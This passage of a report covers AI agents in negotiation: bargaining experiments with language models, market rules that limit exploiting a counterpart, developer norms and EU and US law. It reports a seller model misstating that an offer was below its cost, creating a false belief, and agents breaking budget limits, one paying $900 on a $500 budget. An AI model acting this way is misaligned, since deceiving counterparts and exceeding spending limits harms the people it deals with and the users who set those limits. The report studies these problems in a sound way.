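| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

All ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with exact information. The rules still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, so the losses came almost entirely from pairs in which the buyer bid less than the seller asked. With exact information, sellers asked for more in every model, and buyers bid less in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

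Suppose a buyer values an item at $90 and the seller's cost is $40. A buyer who expects sellers to ask for little more than their costs might bid $50, and a seller who expects buyers to bid close to their values might ask for $80. Each offer makes sense if the other side gives way, but together they prevent a trade that would have produced a combined gain of $50. Mu and colleagues' agents failed to coordinate in a similar way when both reasoned equally deeply. This is only one possible explanation for Erdogan and colleagues' results, because they did not measure what their agents expected of each other. Those agents were also told to maximise their own gains and ran at a low reasoning setting, so they may simply have asked for too much.

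In auctions with four of the models, sellers received a smaller share of the gains when only the buyers had exact information, and a larger share when only the sellers did. The informed side gains from its information rather than from deeper reasoning, as does the bicycle seller who knows the buyer's limit.

More information reduced the total gains in some cases and raised them in others. In a game where two agents swapped two kinds of goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. For GPT-6 Sol, in the markets where the second agent had more scope to profit at the first agent's expense, exact values raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and cut the first agent's by 22.5. With ten kinds of goods, worthwhile swaps were harder to find, and exact values improved the results of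 nine of the ten models.

When a buyer and a seller bargained over a single item, knowing the exact values could lead to more deals but more lopsided ones. With up to six messages, copies of Grok 4.7 that knew the values always reached agreement, while those that knew only that a worthwhile deal existed did so 80% of the time. But sellers who knew the values received 98.7% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

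The researchers also paired four of the models with one another. In the auctions, exact values lowered the total gains of all six pairings, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. The published results average over which model bought and which sold, so they don't show whether one model gained at another's expense.

One conversation between two models shows how a false belief can form. GPT-5.1 wanted to buy an item that it valued at 26.6, and Claude Sonnet 5, the seller, had a cost of 22.4. The seller rejected an offer of 25 as below its cost, although it had just calculated in its private reasoning that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6. The buyer inferred that the cost was probably somewhat above 25 and raised its offer to 26. The seller refused again, giving up a profit of 3.6. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example does not establish an intent to deceive.

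Erdogan and colleagues removed most of the loss in the swapping game by changing who received the information. They gave the exact values to a third copy of the model, which acted as a mediator, and told it to maximise the total gains. The two traders could only accept or reject its proposal. The four models they tested came close to the maximum. But the traders have to trust the mediator, which could use the same information to favour one of them.

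### What a posted price protects and what it costs

Market rules can also reduce how much a trader gains by predicting its counterpart. Suppose a buyer's value and a seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and each trader knows only its own. Under a midpoint rule like the one in the auction above, a seller who expects the buyer to bid its true value does best to ask for (100 + 2 × cost)/3. A seller with a cost of $40 would ask for $60.

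Under a posted price, a neutral party instead sets the price in advance, and the trade happens only if both traders accept that price. The table gives the average gain per meeting under each rule.

| Rule and behaviour | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, both honest | $8.33 | $8.33 | $16.67 |
| Midpoint, both in the standard equilibrium | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 |
| Midpoint, honest buyer and a seller who expects honesty | $3.70 | $11.11 | $14.81 |
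| Neutral posted price of $50 | $6.25 | $6.25 | $12.50 |
| Price posted by the seller | $4.17 | $8.33 | $12.50 |

An honest buyer does best under the midpoint rule if the seller is honest too, but gets only a quarter of the gains if the seller predicts its honesty. The traders' combined gains are then slightly larger than in equilibrium, so a regulator who looked only at efficiency would see no problem. A neutral posted price gives the honest buyer 69% more than it gets from the predicting seller under the midpoint rule. But the traders' combined gains are 11% smaller than in equilibrium and 25% smaller than if both were honest, because some worthwhile trades don't happen. For example, if the buyer's value is $90 and the seller's cost is $60, the seller refuses a posted price of $50, and a trade worth $30 is lost.

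No rule could avoid such losses completely with strategic traders. *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples* (2025) describes Myerson and Satterthwaite's classic theorem that, in general, no mechanism can guarantee every worthwhile trade if traders are free to stay out and nobody subsidises them. The $14.06 in the table is the most that any mechanism can achieve under these conditions in this example. With other distributions of values and costs, a fixed price can guarantee at least half of the largest possible gains if the buyer's median value is higher than the seller's median cost.

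With a posted price, traders only need to know what the item is worth to them and compare that with the price. Predicting the other side doesn't help them. The rule requires more of whoever sets the price. At $25 or $75 instead of $50, the total gain falls to $9.38. If the seller sets the price, the buyer's average gain falls to $4.17, even though the seller knows nothing about this particular buyer.

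### Rules with an obvious best strategy

A trader has a dominant strategy if one way of playing is at least as good as any other, whatever the other traders do. Bidding one's true value in a second-price auction is dominant, but many people don't see why. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2015) defines a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the first point where any other strategy would depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of staying with it.

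Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder in a sealed second-price auction. Bidding $11 might win the item for $7, while bidding $10 might lose. The best result of bidding $11 is therefore better than the worst result of bidding $10. To see that bidding $11 is no improvement, the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each set of bids that rivals might make.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. For a bidder who values the item at $10, quitting at $8 earns nothing, and staying in with a plan to quit at $10 cannot lose money. Above $10, staying in can only lose money or earn nothing, so quitting is obviously right. In laboratory tests of three pairs of mechanisms with the same intended outcomes, people chose the dominant strategy significantly more often in the version that made it obvious. The difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

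For a single item, this simplicity doesn't reduce efficiency, because both auctions give the item to the bidder who values it most, at the same price, if everyone plays the dominant strategy. In some other settings, simplicity limits what a mechanism can achieve. Li proves that with three or more people, no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can carry out Top Trading Cycles, a standard procedure for exchanging goods such as houses without money. A posted price is obviously strategy-proof, but it misses some worthwhile trades.

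These rules assume that traders know their own values. In the oil auction, the right bid depends on what the rivals' bids reveal, so no strategy is dominant and shallow bidders can still overpay. An ascending auction also requires some foresight, because staying in at $8 is safe only for a bidder who will really quit at $10. By contrast, a buyer who faces a posted price makes a single decision. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2016) defines a family of standards that require different amounts of foresight.

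Li also proves that the same rules suit traders who cannot check what the auctioneer does with the other bidders. An auctioneer who receives a sealed bid of $10 could invent a rival bid of $9.99, which would make it unwise to bid honestly. In an ascending auction, a bidder willing to pay $10 should stay in until the price reaches $10, even if the rivals are fictitious. The bidder could still pay too much, because an auctioneer who could predict the bidder's limit could use fictitious rivals to push the price almost up to it.

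### Rules designed for shallow traders

In *Level-k Mechanism Design*, de Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019) found that a designer can achieve nearly the same set of outcomes with traders who think only a step or two ahead as with equilibrium traders. They considered rules that assign a single outcome to each combination of the traders' private information. For such a rule to work whatever level-0 traders do, it must satisfy a condition only slightly weaker than the standard one, which requires that a trader who expects the others to be honest do strictly better by being honest too.

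If level-0 traders are honest and honesty is the best reply to honesty, then level-1 traders are honest too, and so are traders at every higher level. A market that meets the standard condition therefore already works for these traders, and adapting it to their depth of reasoning does not reduce efficiency. If level-0 traders behave differently, higher-level traders may have a best reply other than honesty, and the designer has to adjust the rules accordingly.

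Market rules can be easier to make robust when they are designed for shallow traders. Any designer's model of the traders will be slightly wrong, and making rules robust to small errors is very demanding if traders are in equilibrium. In *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design* (2021), de Clippel and colleagues show that this robustness requires almost nothing extra with level-k traders. But the result covers only small errors, and traders who don't reason in levels at all could still behave unexpectedly.

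Trade between one buyer and one seller may be an exception to the general similarity. In *Mechanism design with level-k types*, Kneeland proves that some set of rules can always get level-k traders to make every worthwhile trade, which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved impossible in general for equilibrium traders. One likely reason is that shallow traders hold false beliefs about each other, so each may accept terms because it expects a larger gain than it will receive. A market that relied on such beliefs would complete every worthwhile trade, but it would be exploiting its customers' limited reasoning.

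## Limits set by developers and by law

Most haggling takes place outside any designed market, so the limits on exploitation there have to come from the companies that build the agents and from general law. Both kinds of limit are hard to apply because a price that an agent chose by modelling the buyer looks just like one that came from good bargaining.

### What developers ask of their agents

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, published in January 2026, which mentions negotiation directly. When Claude acts for one party, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Claude should also never create a false impression, even through technically true statements, and should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

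A Claude agent selling the bicycle from the earlier example could therefore hold out for $92 without revealing that the owner would take $60, but it could not invent a rival buyer. Asking $124 because this buyer always meets the seller halfway is harder to classify. The request is truthful, and it's debatable whether a habit of splitting the difference is a psychological weakness. Anthropic keeps its firmest rules for especially high-stakes behaviour and does not intend the constitution as a rigid legal document, so it leaves cases like this to Claude's judgement.

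OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following social and professional norms. A negotiating counterpart is clearly affected, but the document is founded on faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants its models to obey a chain of command that runs through the Spec, the company, developers and users, even when an individual outcome is controversial.

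Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that users can now explicitly override the principle on controlling side effects. This may matter little in a negotiation, where a worse price for the other side is the aim rather than a side effect. A new provision bars a model from getting round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action, which would cover an agent that had a second agent use a forbidden tactic. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. Outsiders can test a rule more easily than a character, but the rule's writers have to anticipate the tactic.

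Both documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Asking lawyers how to represent a client

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while keeping the outcome fair. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarises the problem as being loyal to the client without overriding the other party's interests. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic is working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. It is weighing how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of an AI counterpart. It has also explored having users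 sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

The rules for lawyers are more permissive than Claude's constitution. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person, but the official comment says that claims about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer could therefore falsely tell the buyer that the owner won't go below $90, while a Claude agent that followed its constitution could not. The Claude agent would be at a disadvantage against an agent that was allowed to make such claims.

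Lawyers have stricter rules about conflicts of interest. A law firm representing both sides of a negotiation normally needs informed written consent from both clients, and in some cases consent isn't enough. In Project Deal, one company's models bargained for everybody. A developer that sold its best model to shops and a cheaper one to their customers would be in a similar position to the law firm, although it would supply the negotiators without directing them.

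### What restraint costs the user

Training can make an agent fairer but reduce what it earns for its owner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries for the trust game, and the one rewarded for equal outcomes earned significantly less than the other.

The evidence on instructions is weaker. In Anthropic's Project Swap, instructions mattered less than the choice of model, so telling an agent to be considerate may not hurt its user's results much, but it may not change the agent's behavior much either. None of the negotiation experiments described earlier compared an agent told not to exploit its counterpart's habits with one that was free to do so.

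Agents also break instructions, most often when the instructions matter. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, highlights this in its summary of the bargaining study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, never exceeded a high budget, but it overspent in 18.7% of cases with a medium budget and 20.2% with a low one. In one case, a buyer's agent with $500 to spend on a phone paid $900. A spending limit in the code would prevent this, but there is no comparably simple check for a price that exploits somebody.

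The bicycle example illustrates the effects of a working restraint. If the seller had to quote the same opening price to the haggler, who always meets the seller halfway, and to the non-haggler, the best price for the seller would be $92. The haggler would then pay $76 instead of $92, and the seller's average gain would fall from $32 to $24. But if more than two-thirds of buyers were hagglers, the seller would do better to ask everyone for $124. The hagglers would still pay $92 and the others would leave, so the restraint would reduce sales without helping anyone.

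### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains two prohibitions closely related to this subject. The article has applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires that behaviour be materially distorted and that significant harm result or be reasonably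 likely. Neither provision requires the distortion to be intended.

Ordinary shallow reasoning probably falls outside the listed vulnerabilities. Thinking only two steps ahead is not a disability, and students and executives do it as often as anyone else. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude situations, such as loneliness, that anyone may experience regardless of social or economic position. An agent that looked for shallow reasoners among children or people with dementia would more likely be exploiting a listed vulnerability.

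The ban on manipulative techniques has no such list, and the Commission recognises in its guidelines that these techniques often exploit cognitive biases. An agent that opened generously to create false trust and then cut its offers, as the simulated senders in the study by Alon and colleagues did, might qualify as manipulative. Significant harm would be harder to prove. The Commission counts financial harm and considers its scale and whether it accumulates. In the study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, weak buyers overpaid by about 2%, which is $10 on a $500 phone, or $400 a year for a household that spends $20,000 through its agent. A court might not consider that significant for a single household. But the ban also mentions harm to a group of persons, so one could argue that small losses to millions of people count together.

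Article 5 leaves a further gap when both sides use agents. It concerns distortions of a person's behaviour, but in this case the party that gives in too early is a program. A regulator would have to argue that misleading the agent also distorted its user's decision.

### European consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is easier to apply because it has no threshold of significant harm. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer. This consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, but in the 2024 *Compass Banca* case the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair such a person's decisions. The Commission's 2021 guidance also allows authorities to assess a highly personalised practice, such as an agent working out one customer's habits,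 from the point of view of the single person it targeted.

The directive covers only businesses' dealings with consumers, so it wouldn't apply to employees who trade snowboards through their agents. It is also unclear under the directive when modelling a customer violates professional diligence, since good salespeople have always modelled their customers.

Since 2022, a separate directive on consumer rights has required online traders to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making to personalise a price. The rule fits a shop that shows different prices to different visitors, but it is less clear how it applies to haggling, where every price is personal to some extent.

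The proposed Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on subjects including manipulative design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act is not yet law as of December 2026.

### American law

In the United States, a court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. It usually looks for both an unfair process, such as hidden terms or a lack of real choice, and grossly one-sided terms. According to the official comment to the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for most states' sales law, the aim is to prevent oppression and unfair surprise, not to correct for superior bargaining power.

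Courts rarely grant relief from a contract because of price alone. *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969) is a well-known exception, in which a New York court relieved a couple on welfare who had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. In Project Deal, the advantage of having the stronger model was worth 12% to 13% of the average price. Even the gap for the broken bicycle, which sold for $65 with one agent and $38 with the other, was proportionally much smaller than the freezer's.

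The Federal Trade Commission Act is better suited to exploitation at scale. It prohibits practices that cause substantial injury to consumers if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury and it is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In a 1980 policy statement, the Commission accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. People can hardly avoid a loss they do not notice, and the losses in Project Deal seem to have gone unnoticed. A company accused of this would reply that its agent lowers costs or completes more sales, and the Commission would have to weigh those benefits against the injury.

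Market-manipulation law is stricter but narrower, since it doesn't cover ordinary bargaining such as haggling over a car. American law defines spoofing partly by the intent to cancel an order, so prosecutors have to prove that intent. In the first criminal case, against the trader Michael Coscia, they had testimony from the programmer who built the software, as well as trading records in which 36% of the small orders on one exchange were filled but fewer than 0.1% of the large ones. A program that learned to manipulate by itself, as Cartea and colleagues predict some will, would leave similar trading records but perhaps no such testimony. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals, whatever the intent.

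New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. A business that uses an algorithm to set a price from a customer's personal data must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The customer does not learn from this notice whether the data raised the price or by how much.

### Loyalty against scale

The first argument for allowing agents to exploit their counterparts is loyalty to the user. People who send an agent to sell a car want the best price for it, and hard bargaining is lawful. An agent that secretly went easy on the buyer would be giving away its user's money to satisfy its developer's idea of fairness. OpenAI argues more generally that a company would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of the social good. Restraint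 by one agent also does little good if the agent it bargains with is unrestrained.

But loyalty to a client doesn't require doing everything that would profit them. A lawyer may not lie about material facts, however much the client would gain. Harvard's Program on Negotiation suggests that human negotiators ask whether they would want others to treat them the same way, and whether they would be comfortable if a newspaper reported their conduct fully and fairly. A seller who refuses to go below $92 passes both tests easily. Asking one customer for $124 because a file shows that they always split the difference is more doubtful, and many sellers who do it would rather the customer didn't know.

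The opposing argument is that exploitation by agents can reach more people and is hard to notice. A skilled car dealer meets a few customers a day, and they can compare notes or bring a friend who knows cars. A company's agent can pool what it learns from thousands of conversations and apply it to everyone at once. Zhu, Sun and colleagues, whom Gilbert + Tobin quotes, expect large merchants to run capable models in the cloud while their customers rely on small ones on their own devices. Small losses on each purchase would then always fall on the same people.

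These arguments are less opposed than they look. The defence of hard bargaining assumes that a customer who gets bad deals will eventually find out and go elsewhere. If customers do find out, competition can discipline an exploitative seller without any new rule, but otherwise the seller's advantage lasts as long as the habit it depends on. This difference in kind comes more from the customer's lack of a comparison than from the agent's depth of reasoning, and it would apply equally to an agent that overcharged people by simple good bargaining. A rule aimed at the harm would therefore not require proof of how the agent arrived at its price.

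### What an enforcer would have to see

Four kinds of rule seem feasible, and they differ mainly in how much an enforcer has to know.

| Rule | What the enforcer would have to observe | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of agent quality | The model, settings and customer records behind each negotiation | Naming the model but omitting the records |
| Outcome audits | Prices and failed negotiations for comparable customers | Recognising the auditor's test purchases |
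| Equal-quality agents | Both sides' models, computing budgets and information | Adding better instructions or data to the same model |
| Cooling-off period | Dates of purchase and cancellation, and whether the refund arrived | Making cancellation tedious |

Disclosure is the easiest limit to require, but an agent's quality is hard to put on a label. GPT-5 outbargained business students over a property but not over a job offer, so a single score could mislead. Disclosure can also backfire. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues told students that their extortionate opponent was a computer, the students gave in to it more over a long game.

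An audit examines results, so it can catch harm that victims do not notice. The enforcer could send the same request many times, changing only the customer's apparent history or the quality of the customer's agent, and compare the prices. Suppose prices for one item have a standard deviation of 10% of the average. Detecting a 12.5% gap between two groups would then take about 10 negotiations in each group, while a 2% gap would take about 400. Using human shoppers for those 800 negotiations would be expensive, but software can run them overnight. The enforcer also has to count negotiations that end without a deal, because a seller could otherwise improve its record by driving away the customers it cannot exploit. A price gap wouldn't prove that the agent had modelled anyone. The law would have to set the largest gap allowed.

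Requiring both sides to have equal agents would address the imbalance most directly, but equality is the hardest condition to verify. Two copies of one model are not equal if only one has records of thousands of earlier deals. The weaker side's agent also needs access to the negotiation. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, points out that a car dealer who restricts what an independent shopping agent can see may leave the consumer at a disadvantage, however capable the agent is. Kern's interviewee runs a company that sells such agents and so has a commercial interest in the question. A more modest rule would forbid businesses to refuse or penalise customers' agents. An enforcer could check compliance by making the same enquiry with and without an agent.

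Cooling-off periods need the least information, and the EU already has one. Consumers can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 traders have had to provide an online function for cancelling. The comparable US federal rule gives three business days but covers mainly door-to-door and similar sales, not online ones. A right to cancel helps only buyers who discover a better price in time. An agent that kept searching after the purchase could do that automatically. It could also threaten to cancel in order to renegotiate every purchase, and sellers would probably raise their prices to cover the cost.
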